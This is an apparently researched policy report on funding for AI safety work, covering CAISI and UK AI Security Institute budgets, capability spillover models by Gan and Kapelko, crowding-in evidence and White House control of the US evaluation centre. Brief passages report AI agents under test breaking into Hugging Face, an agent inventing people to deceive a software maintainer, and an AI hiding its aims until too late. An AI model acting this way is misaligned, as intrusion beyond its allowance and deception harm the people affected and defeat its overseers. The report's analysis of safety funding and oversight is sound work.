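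Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, sponsored a bill to establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill would provide $20 million a year, but Obernolte thinks the centre will need about $100 million. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, agreed at a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI needs more. He said the experts it wants could easily earn more in private companies.

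Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists made a similar complaint about AI research as a whole in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*. They asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

ARIA, a government funder, cancelled its plan to train specialized AI for writing proofs because companies would probably soon develop many of the same abilities. That decision supports the charge that public funding is poorly aimed. Paul Christiano guessed that his work on human feedback brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He was not writing about public money, but his guess comes closest to the pure version of the third view, at least for capabilities.

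### Public and private money

The British package of October 2026 came to around £600 million, or $800 million, according to the broadcaster CNA. About two-thirds was for security in a broad sense: £165 million for defence against biological threats, £130 million for cyber defence and £120 million for the AI Security Institute. The rest included £60 million to invest in British companies, £60 million for AI research and procurement contracts, £18 million for a chip design academy and £15 million for a prize. Calling all of it safety spending would therefore overstate the safety budget by half.

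The Budget four days later gave some larger figures. Professional Security reported £154 million for cyber defences and £140 million for the government's Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. The two lists overlap, so adding them would count much of the money twice.

In the United States, NSF requests $655 million for AI in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). The request covers basic theory, data, workforce training and more, and NSF does not present it as a safety budget. In July 2026, the White House pledged $5 billion to promote AI in science. Kovac reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, so the pledge probably includes some of NSF's $655 million.

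The largest public sum would pay for computers. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure as part of its defence plans, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

On the private side, CNA put Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses at more than $12 billion. Tom's Hardware, citing Financial Times figures compiled after first-quarter results, reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025.

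| Money | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI package of October 2026 | About £600 million ($800 million) | Unclear, probably several years | CNA |
| Part of that package for the AI Security Institute | £120 million ($160 million) | Unclear, probably several years | HM Treasury |
| CAISI | $10 million | One year (fiscal 2026) | FedScoop |
| NSF spending on AI (requested) | $655 million | One year (fiscal 2027) | NSF |
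| US pledge for AI in science | $5 billion | Unclear | Kovac |
| US government-owned AI infrastructure (requested) | $46 billion | One-time request | MeriTalk |
| Anthropic's operating expenses | More than $12 billion | One year (2025) | CNA |
| Capital spending of four technology companies (planned) | About $725 billion | One year (2026) | Tom's Hardware |

Anthropic spends the equivalent of CAISI's yearly budget in about seven hours, and of NSF's yearly AI budget in about 20 days. If the AI Security Institute spends its extra £120 million over four years, it will have about $40 million more a year, enough to cover Anthropic's costs for little more than a day.

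These comparisons make public safety work look smaller than it is, because most of the private money does not pay for research. Operating expenses include serving customers and selling to them. Capital spending goes mainly on data centres and their equipment, some of which runs ordinary websites and business software. The comparisons still show that no grant programme in this area could change the pace of AI much just by adding to total spending.

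The $46 billion request, by contrast, is about 6 per cent of what the four companies planned to spend in a year, and the government could use the computers for any military purpose, including building more capable AI. But the administration wanted Congress to approve the money through reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the need for Democratic votes in the Senate. That looks unlikely to work once Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027.

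### What Congress has proposed for 2027

NSF's overall budget is much less certain than the AI part of it. The White House asked for $3.96 billion in ordinary annual funding for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, describes this as a 55 per cent cut from the $8.75 billion Congress approved for 2026. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $7 billion.

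On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would keep NSF's budget almost level. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $8.8 billion for NSF and $1.1 billion for NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. CAISI's present $10 million is less than 1 per cent of NIST's total, so that total does little to show what CAISI will get. Obernolte's bill would not determine CAISI's funding either, because it only authorizes spending and Congress has to provide the money separately. The House science committee approved the bill in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Obernolte proposed raising the figure to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

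None of the 12 annual spending bills had become law by 30 November. The House had passed three and the Senate none (IBTimes UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*). A temporary law keeps the government open until 11 December, and Congress had not agreed on a replacement by 3 December (The Rio Times, *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown*, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate committee, expected another extension until February or March (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). An extension would broadly continue existing funding and leave the final decision to the new Congress.

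Judging by the previous year, NSF will probably end up closer to the Senate's figure than to the White House's. For fiscal 2026 the administration sought a 57 per cent cut, and Congress settled on $8.8 billion, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. But an agency might not spend everything Congress gives it. At the July hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that had been held up, and he said he did not know the details.

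How NSF's budget is divided may affect safety more than the total does. The White House's request would give AI about a sixth of the agency's ordinary funding and close its directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. Most of the work at TRAILS, the trust institute in Maryland, is social science, law and policy. An NSF table with the same $655 million total for AI assigns only $15 million to that directorate, so NSF could close it and keep almost the same AI budget, but lose much of its research on how people and institutions deal with AI. The Senate draft rejects the closure, and the House version does not mention it.

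The Association of American Universities (AAU) says the request would also substantially cut programmes that support AI. NSF's AI figure of $655 million does not obviously fit with that claim, but the agency warns that its AI figures may overlap with other topics, so a programme could shrink without the AI total changing much.

### How small the safety field is

A sum that is tiny compared with private AI spending can still be large compared with spending on safety. The most useful estimate of safety spending is still Philip Fox's 2025 figure for alignment, which is less than $400 million a year worldwide. An extra $40 million a year for the AI Security Institute would be about a tenth of that.

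The answer depends heavily on what counts as safety spending. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a company devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to safety. If Anthropic spent 5 per cent of its 2025 operating expenses on safety, the total would be $600 million, more than Fox's figure for the whole world. A company might include the work of making its chatbot refuse dangerous requests, while Fox was mainly interested in whether advanced AI will pursue the goals people intend.

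The field also appears small when measured by its share of papers. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2 per cent of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. It classified the articles with a program and defined safety broadly, including work on explaining models' decisions as well as on preventing harmful behaviour. Research on catastrophic risk would be a smaller share. The estimate predates most of the work on modern chatbots, and companies do not publish everything they learn, so the current share could be quite different.

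Suppose companies spend $100 billion a year on making AI more capable, and the world spends $400 million on making it safer. The first number is invented and the second is Fox's upper limit. A government then starts a $100 million safety programme, but four-fifths of the money funds work that advances capabilities. Spending on capabilities rises by 0.08 per cent and spending on safety by 5 per cent. So even a programme that mostly advances capabilities can raise safety spending by a much larger percentage than capability spending.

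This is a reasonable argument for supporters, but it is based on spending rather than results. One published method can be worth far more to companies than it cost, as Christiano's critic believed about human feedback. And 5 per cent more safety research might lower the risk by far less than 5 per cent, particularly if it is on problems companies would have solved anyway.

A state programme can contribute access as well as money. The AI Security Institute can test several companies' models before release, which an outside group with the same budget might never be allowed to do. Extra money helps such a body most when it is short of staff. If a skilled tester costs $400,000 a year including equipment, CAISI's $10 million pays for 25 testers and Obernolte's $100 million would pay for 250.

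### The driverless-vehicle races

DARPA helped start the driverless-car industry with a small amount of money. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest without a driver. Nobody won, and the best vehicle, built at Carnegie Mellon University, went just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's team won $2 million. At a third contest in 2007, vehicles had to follow traffic rules in a mock town, and Carnegie Mellon won.

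DARPA paid $5.5 million in prizes and also spent money on running the races and supporting some of the teams. Google then hired several of the leading engineers, including Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and Chris Urmson, the technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team. In 2009, Google started a driverless-car project that became Waymo, which now sells rides in cars without drivers.

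The races built on earlier work. In the 1990s Ernst Dickmanns's group in Germany had cars that could drive themselves on motorways with a person ready to take over, and in 1995 a Carnegie Mellon van steered itself most of the way across the United States. Sensors and computers were also getting cheaper. DARPA probably brought the industry forward by some years by showing what was possible and bringing together the people who would build it.

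Supporters can cite this example and say that a few million dollars was enough to attract talented people to a neglected problem. Critics can point out that a technology company hired the engineers and built a commercial product, while the army came nowhere near Congress's goal of having a third of its ground combat vehicles operate without crews by 2015. A contest for defensive AI could similarly do more for commercial AI than for defence.

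Driverless cars are an unusually successful case, however. DARPA's first contest for automated hacking, in 2016, did not lead to a comparable boom. DARPA's money and publicity also stood out in 2004 because companies were investing very little in driverless cars. When the AI Cyber Challenge began in 2023, companies were already investing billions of dollars in the language models that the teams would use. A small programme today has a better chance of making a similar difference in interpretability or control, where there is less private money, than in general coding agents.

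### Whether public money draws in private money

If a government pays for research that a company was about to do, the company can save its own money, and total research spending hardly changes. Economists call this crowding out. Public money can also crowd in private money, for example by paying for an expensive laboratory that companies then use, or by leading to a discovery that they want to develop. Even a small programme could then have a large effect.

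Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), using data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on firms in France. Governments may give more to industries that are already growing, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the economists looked at changes in defence research. When a country spends more on its military because of a war or a change of government, aerospace companies receive far more research money than textile companies, whether or not aerospace has become more promising.

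Moretti and his colleagues found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in research that companies paid for themselves. Companies in the same industry in other countries also did more research. This is good evidence against the idea that public money usually just replaces private money.

Pierre Azoulay and three colleagues studied medical research in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, published in 2019. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) consists of institutes that mostly specialize in particular diseases. Each funds its best-scored applications until its money runs out. A cancer project can therefore get funded while an equally good diabetes project using similar science does not, because the cancer institute has more money left. The economists used these chance differences in funding to compare areas of research,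 then traced grants through scientific papers to the patents that cited them.

An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to a net gain of 2.7 patents by private companies. About half of the patents linked to NIH funding concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for. This result shows that companies build on public science, but patent counts don't measure how much they spend doing so.

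The percentages from defence research cannot be applied directly to AI. In an industry where the government and companies each spend $1 billion on research, if a 10 per cent increase in public money ($100 million) raises private spending by 5 per cent ($50 million), each public dollar attracts 50 cents. Suppose instead that companies spend $100 billion a year on AI research while NSF spends $655 million. A 10 per cent increase in NSF's AI budget would cost about $66 million, and a 5 per cent increase in private spending would be $5 billion. Each public dollar would have to attract about $76, which is hard to believe.

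Drug companies can protect a discovery with a patent, while AI companies depend more on the supply of chips and a small number of highly skilled people. If these are scarce, government projects that use them leave fewer for companies. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that much US government research spending went into higher pay for scientists and engineers, which also made research more expensive for companies that received no public money. In AI, public spending seems more likely to raise the cost of chips and experienced researchers than of students, since grants can train more students. NSF says that about 30 per cent of the students at its joint research centres with industry go to work for member companies after their training, though those centres cover many fields besides AI.

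Public agencies often cite matching money as evidence that their programmes attract investment. NSF says that $135 million for its Regional Innovation Engines, which support new technologies in particular parts of the country, produced more than $1.5 billion in matching commitments within two years, or about $11 for every dollar NSF spent. But the commitments include money from state and local governments, and some of the investors would presumably have spent the money anyway. If 90 per cent of the total would have been spent without the programme, the programme attracted about $150 million, or roughly one dollar for each dollar NSF spent.

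Some AI projects also have matching support. NSF and NVIDIA, for example, are funding open AI infrastructure for science in nearly equal shares. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has up to £300 million of government and company support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). HM Treasury's figures suggest £100 million of this is public money and up to £200 million is credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Credits may cost a company much less than their face value if it has spare computing power, and they also get researchers used to its products. The credits could be very useful to the lab, but they shouldn't be counted as £200 million of additional safety research.

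### What crowding in would mean for each side

Crowding in is a problem for the third view, because it would make a programme's effect larger than its budget suggests. Whether this helps the case of supporters or critics depends on how companies respond. If a grant for detecting hidden behaviour leads companies to hire more people for the same work, the public gets more safety than it paid for. Companies could also use the grant's results to build better agents, which would produce more capability spillover than the grant alone.

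The defence study cannot show which of these would happen, because it measured all private research in an industry, not just research with the same purpose as the public money. The medical study gives some reason for caution, since many patents were for diseases that the original grant was not about. Companies develop discoveries into whatever makes them money, and in AI that will usually be a more capable product.

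Supporters therefore have to choose between arguing that public money funds work companies would not and arguing that it attracts private investment. Work that companies would never sell, such as finding out that current tools cannot detect a backdoor in a large language model, probably needs public money, but for the same reason it probably will not attract much private money. A tool that finds software flaws can attract plenty of investment, but companies might well have paid for it without public funding.

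A government can partly change this by creating demand. If it required AI sold to hospitals to pass a test for hidden backdoors, the sellers would have a reason to build on public research into detecting them. Agencies could also make their reports of matching money more useful by stating, for each project, how much was cash, how much the partner had already planned to spend, and how much went to safety work.

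## When research that also advances capabilities still lowers risk

A grant can have capability spillover and still make a catastrophe less likely, if the safety work it adds is worth more than the time it costs. Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in T months, and safety researchers around the world do v units of useful work a month. By then they will have done v × T units. A grant adds a units of safety work, but its spillover brings dangerous AI forward by b months. The total becomes v × (T − b) + a, which is larger than v × T when

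a > v × b.

T has dropped out, so a funder can use this rule without knowing when dangerous AI will arrive.

If v is 100 and a is 30, the break-even point is 0.3 months, or about nine days. If spillover brings dangerous AI forward by three days, the field loses 10 units of work, so the grant still adds 20 on balance. Spillover of 15 days means losing 50 units, and the grant does harm. Both a and b should include only what would not have happened without the grant.

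Philip Fox estimated in 2025 that the world spends at most about $33 million a month on alignment. Britain's Alignment Project has £27 million, or about $36 million. If it produces as much safety per dollar as other alignment spending, it does harm only if it brings dangerous AI forward by more than about a month. By comparison, Paul Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT had brought very powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. But if only a fifth of the project's money funds safety work that nobody else would have done, that threshold falls to about a week. It would also be lower if the field has grown since Fox's estimate.

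The rule treats all months alike, although a month of safety research may be worth much more once researchers have better AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss the view that slowing AI down also slows safety research, because researchers need powerful systems to study and can use them as assistants. They reply that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have each generation of systems for only half as long, so they will have done less safety work by the time AI reaches any given level.

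A funder should therefore use the value of v at the stage that the spillover shortens. If AI assistants have raised v from 100 to 300 by then, the same 30 units of work make up for only three lost days. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that laws and international agreements also take time, and that better AI can do little to speed them up. Losing a month therefore leaves less time for these as well as for research.

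### Small sums and influential ideas

If the effects of research are proportional to spending, public money advances safety by much more time than it advances capabilities. Suppose the world spends $400 million a year on safety and $100 billion on capabilities (the second figure is invented). The $100 million programme that puts four-fifths of its money into capabilities would then fund about 18 days of the world's safety work with $20 million, and about seven hours of its capability work with the other $80 million. A funder could therefore make serious mistakes in choosing projects and still advance safety more than capabilities.

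A single influential idea can speed up capabilities by more than the programme helps safety. Christiano's critic thought ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as $10 billion of extra investment. In the same example, $10 billion pays for more than a month of capability work, about twice what the programme adds to safety. If the programme had a one-in-ten chance of producing such an idea, the expected loss would be under four days, and the programme would still be worth funding. It would stop being worth funding if that chance were better than even.

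A funder cannot learn much about spillover into capabilities from a typical project, because most projects will probably have almost none and the average depends on a few that change how the whole industry works. Safety results can be just as uneven, since one good method for detecting deception might be worth more than all the other projects together. For each proposal, reviewers should ask what companies would do with the result if the project succeeded completely.

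### Gan's model with spillover

Gan calculates this in more detail, modeling one AI company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers 18 months, from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms the best human experts. During that time, people may permanently lose control of AI. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage. A regulator can tell the company how to divide its computing power, but must limit both the services customers lose and any delay in progress.

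Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed with 5 per cent of computing power used for safety. Gan took this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating it from data. Gan also assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance to 40 per cent, which amounts to assuming that safety research is fairly productive.

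Raising safety's share of computing power to 14.5 per cent by cutting customers' share lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 58 per cent. Gan then adds spillover by letting each unit of safety computing power count as a fifth of a unit of capability research. The table shows results for the version in which customers can use all the computing power freed at the end of the period.

| Assumptions about safety research | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Chance with more safety research |
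|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| Baseline with spillover | 75.0% | 58.7% |
| Extra computing power makes safety research faster | 59.2% | 35.2% |
| Extra computing power makes safety research faster, with spillover | 59.2% | 36.2% |
| Safety research is weak, transfers poorly to stronger models and has spillover | 98.6% | 98.1% |

Spillover makes little difference in this model. Under Gan's baseline formulas, it ends the period about six days earlier, while the extra safety research adds as much knowledge as six months of work at the old rate. Gan did not test complete spillover, in which safety computing power does as much for capabilities as capability research does. The formulas imply that this would end the period almost a month early but still leave about five months' worth of extra safety knowledge. In the last row of the table, the extra research achieves almost nothing,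 mainly because the research is ineffective.

Gan also finds that knowing whether spillover exists would be valuable. Spillover gives customers better models sooner, so a regulator who knew about it could take more computing power from them and still keep their total losses within the limit. In the baseline case, the regulator could then lower the chance of catastrophe by another 5.4 percentage points, assuming somebody can identify spillover perfectly and at no cost.

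Gan's scenario is only loosely comparable to public grants. The company can spend far more on safety than any government programme, the regulator can enforce its decisions, and the danger ends after 18 months. Spillover also rises smoothly with computing power, so the scenario excludes sudden jumps from a single idea such as human feedback.

### Kapelko's critical overlap

Kapelko (2026) reaches a less reassuring result in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, a single-author preprint whose model nobody has tested against data. Kapelko imagines an organization that helps AI companies share computing power and data, charges them for each deal and spends the fees on alignment research. The fund succeeds if safety research reaches the required level before the leading company has a reason to rush out a dangerous system.

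Some of the alignment money speeds up capabilities instead. If ρ (rho) is that share, Kapelko finds that the fund can succeed only when

ρ < A/(A + B).

A is larger when the leading company is further from releasing the system, when companies do more safety research before a release, and when safety spending is more efficient. B is larger when more safety work remains and when each leaked dollar does more to speed up AI. The money the fund needs is proportional to 1/(A(1 − ρ) − Bρ). With invented values of 3 for A and 1 for B, an overlap of 50 per cent requires three times as much money as no overlap, and 70 per cent requires 15 times as much. The critical overlap is 75 per cent, at or above which no amount of money is enough.

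Kapelko's theorem shows that, above the critical overlap, the fund cannot win the race however large it gets. It does not show that people would be safer without the fund, so it does not establish Kapelko's claim that a well-funded programme above that overlap is "strictly worse than inaction".

In a stricter version of the model, where safety builds up gradually, a large enough fund hurts its own chances of success if its research overlaps with capabilities at all. But Kapelko's formulas imply that extra money starts to do this only once the part that leaks into capabilities speeds up AI as much as everything else combined. A public grant programme would need an extraordinarily influential idea to get near that point.

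Kapelko and Gan disagree mainly because they model spillover differently. In Gan's model, a company that doubles its research computing power speeds up progress by only about 41 per cent. In Kapelko's, leaked money adds directly to the growth rate, and its effect never diminishes. There is no good evidence on which model is closer to the truth for safety grants.

No one can yet calculate the critical overlap for a real programme, either. Kapelko would measure ρ with the capabilities correlation, which does not measure the share of a grant that leaks into capabilities. Kapelko would also take the leakage per dollar of interpretability research from *Safetywashing*, but that paper leaves interpretability out.

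### Safety work that replaces later efforts

Some people who worry about catastrophe think safety grants add less than they appear to. AI companies already pay for safety work that protects their reputation or keeps them out of court, so a grant for the same work saves them money but adds little safety. Visible failures also lead companies and governments to do more safety work, so a grant that prevents those failures may remove the reason for the extra effort.

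In the example with 30 units of extra work, if the grant prevents an embarrassing incident that would have led companies to do 25 units themselves, it adds only five units. The break-even point then falls from nine days to a day and a half.

Visible failures change behaviour. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Since then, AI companies have had stronger commercial reasons to spend on safety.

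But warnings do not always prompt a response in time, as the long delay in repairing PHP showed. When the response comes that late, warnings are a poor substitute for preventing the problem. The incidents that serve as warnings can also hurt people, and an AI that hides its aims may give no warning until it is too late to respond. Some who accept the objection would delay using methods for controlling AI until systems could do irreversible harm, so that more warnings appear first. That seems reckless, because nobody knows when AI will reach that point, and companies would have little practice with the methods when they needed them.

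The objection is most convincing for work that makes today's products behave better. It is much weaker for theoretical research that only future systems will need, or for ways of checking that countries keep to an AI treaty, since neither prevents today's visible failures. Public testing even produces warnings. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an agent had invented people to deceive a software maintainer.

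### Safer systems and riskier use

Companies may also respond to safer AI by taking more risks with it. Economists have argued about this effect, called risk compensation, since the 1970s, when Sam Peltzman claimed that people drove more dangerously in safer cars.

For AI, the effect on total risk depends on how much more people use a system once it seems safer. Suppose research cuts the risk from each use of an AI agent by 40 per cent, and companies then use agents 50 per cent more. Total risk still falls, to 90 per cent of what it was (0.6 × 1.5). If use grows by more than about 67 per cent, total risk goes up.

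In other fields, risk compensation rarely cancels the whole benefit of a safety measure. A 2003 study of American seat-belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that the laws reduced deaths, with no significant sign of more careless driving. Risk compensation could be greater in AI, because a driver who takes more risks may die in a crash, while an AI company bears little of the harm from a catastrophe. But companies are unlikely to take more risks because of an improvement they barely notice, so a method that prevents a very rare failure will probably change their behaviour less than one that fixes a daily annoyance.

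A government can limit risk compensation by capping the total risk or by stopping dangerous releases. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that much safety research is of little use without this ability. If a test shows that a system is dangerous but nobody can delay its release, the test achieves very little. They also point out that methods for controlling AI work only up to a certain level of capability, so somebody has to be able to stop development before AI passes that level.

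### Programme rules that improve the odds

Choosing the right topics is the easiest way to increase a and reduce b. NSF's safe-learning programme and AISI's systemic grants both excluded work likely to have spillover, but nobody seems to have measured how much difference this made. The best evidence for choosing by topic is still the 2024 correlations, which show that some safety problems did not shrink as models improved. Funders can also be too cautious in choosing topics, because a study that no company could use to improve its AI may not help any company make its AI safer either.

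A funder could also pay only for projects whose measured overlap is below a set limit, as Kapelko proposes. For most research, overlap can't be measured in advance because the method does not exist yet. The funder could instead pay for a small pilot, test the resulting method, and then decide whether to fund the rest. Researchers would have a reason to choose capability tests on which their method shows no effect, so someone else should choose the tests.

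Companies do not keep good records of the overlap. Gan reports that Anthropic used approximate labels to estimate that about 6 per cent of its research computing power went to safety during one week of 2026. The company plans its computing power as a whole, not by individual job. Gan adds that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 requires internal controls and outside auditors but sets no amount of computing power for safety. Auditors would need better records to check how a company divides its research.

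Staged publication can reduce b, though it also reduces a somewhat. Suppose publishing a method immediately would add 30 units of safety work but bring dangerous AI forward by 0.4 months. With v at 100, the net effect is −10. If the researchers first share it only with safety teams and a few trusted universities, they might add 25 units and bring dangerous AI forward by 0.1 months, for a net gain of 15. These figures are invented, and the gain depends on keeping the method private, which can be difficult, as the leaks before the PHP repair show. Delay also helps little if the trusted group includes the companies most able to use the method to improve their models.

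A funder can give defenders early access to AI that finds software flaws. Open models catch up within months, so early access helps organizations that patch quickly much more than it helps most hospitals, which patch slowly. It also does very little to advance AI capabilities when the government only pays for some defenders to use an existing model.

Funding for patching has the best evidence behind it, because people cannot repair flaws as fast as AI now finds them. Repairing old code does almost nothing to make AI more capable. However, it does not help anyone keep control of an AI system already running inside their own network.

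Independent evaluation also does little to advance capabilities if the evaluators report how a model fails without publishing a way to improve it. It adds to safety only if they can publish what they find, or at least tell someone able and willing to act. The US government's evaluation centre shows how easily officials can take that independence away.

### The American evaluation centre

NIST set up the centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after an order by President Joe Biden. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"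 by foreign governments.

Those risks include several of the most serious ones, so the new name alone did not mean less work on catastrophic risks. The second task is harder to combine with evaluation. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, criticized the centre's new role as industry's main point of contact in government. The original institute was also meant to work with universities and civil society. Oduro, of the research organization Data & Society, was mainly concerned about bias and discrimination, which she thought the institute had neglected under Biden too.

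In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher took over the centre, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In May the White House told the centre to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

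In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. The centre kept testing models and advising other agencies. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in these tests. Other officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The Hindustan Times account relies on unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

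Keeping some results secret can make sense. A report that explains how a model broke into a power company's network, for example, would help attackers. But a government can remove the details or wait until people have patched the flaw, as the AI Cyber Challenge did. A general halt also hides results that wouldn't help attackers, such as whether a model tried to deceive its testers.

The centre still had no permanent director in November 2026, when the Associated Press published an investigation titled *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The director who took over after April had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre had also been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former government officials told the Associated Press that its staff now reported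 informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in institutions with so much influence. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

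Both could be right. A centre that reports to the White House may find it easier to get a dangerous release delayed, because the people it warns have the power to act. But those people also want American companies to stay ahead, and the public cannot tell whether they ignored an unpublished warning. None of these reports shows that anyone has altered a finding, but the halt in publication does damage on its own, because other governments, university researchers and competing companies can no longer learn from the centre's tests.

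Not all AI companies have welcomed a weaker evaluator. OpenAI defended the centre in talks with officials and later asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company may prefer a civilian agency it knows to security officials who might block its products. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, warned in June that excessive testing by any agency could slow releases and innovation.

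Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The bill to put the centre into law had already passed the House science committee unanimously in June. According to Roll Call, it would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize money for each year from 2027 to 2032. It would also limit how many technical experts the centre can hire. Jay Obernolte, the sponsor, proposed removing that limit but withdrew the amendment because nobody knew the right number. He is also working on a larger draft with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would combine the centre's legal status with rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws, which could make it much harder to pass.

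Legal status would make the centre harder to close, but it alone would not stop a president from dismissing the director or delaying reports. Congress could require the centre to publish its results by a deadline, give written reasons for anything it leaves out, and send the full version to congressional committees. Congress could also give the director a fixed term. These protections would cost very little, and without them the public might never see a report, even if Congress increased the centre's budget tenfold.
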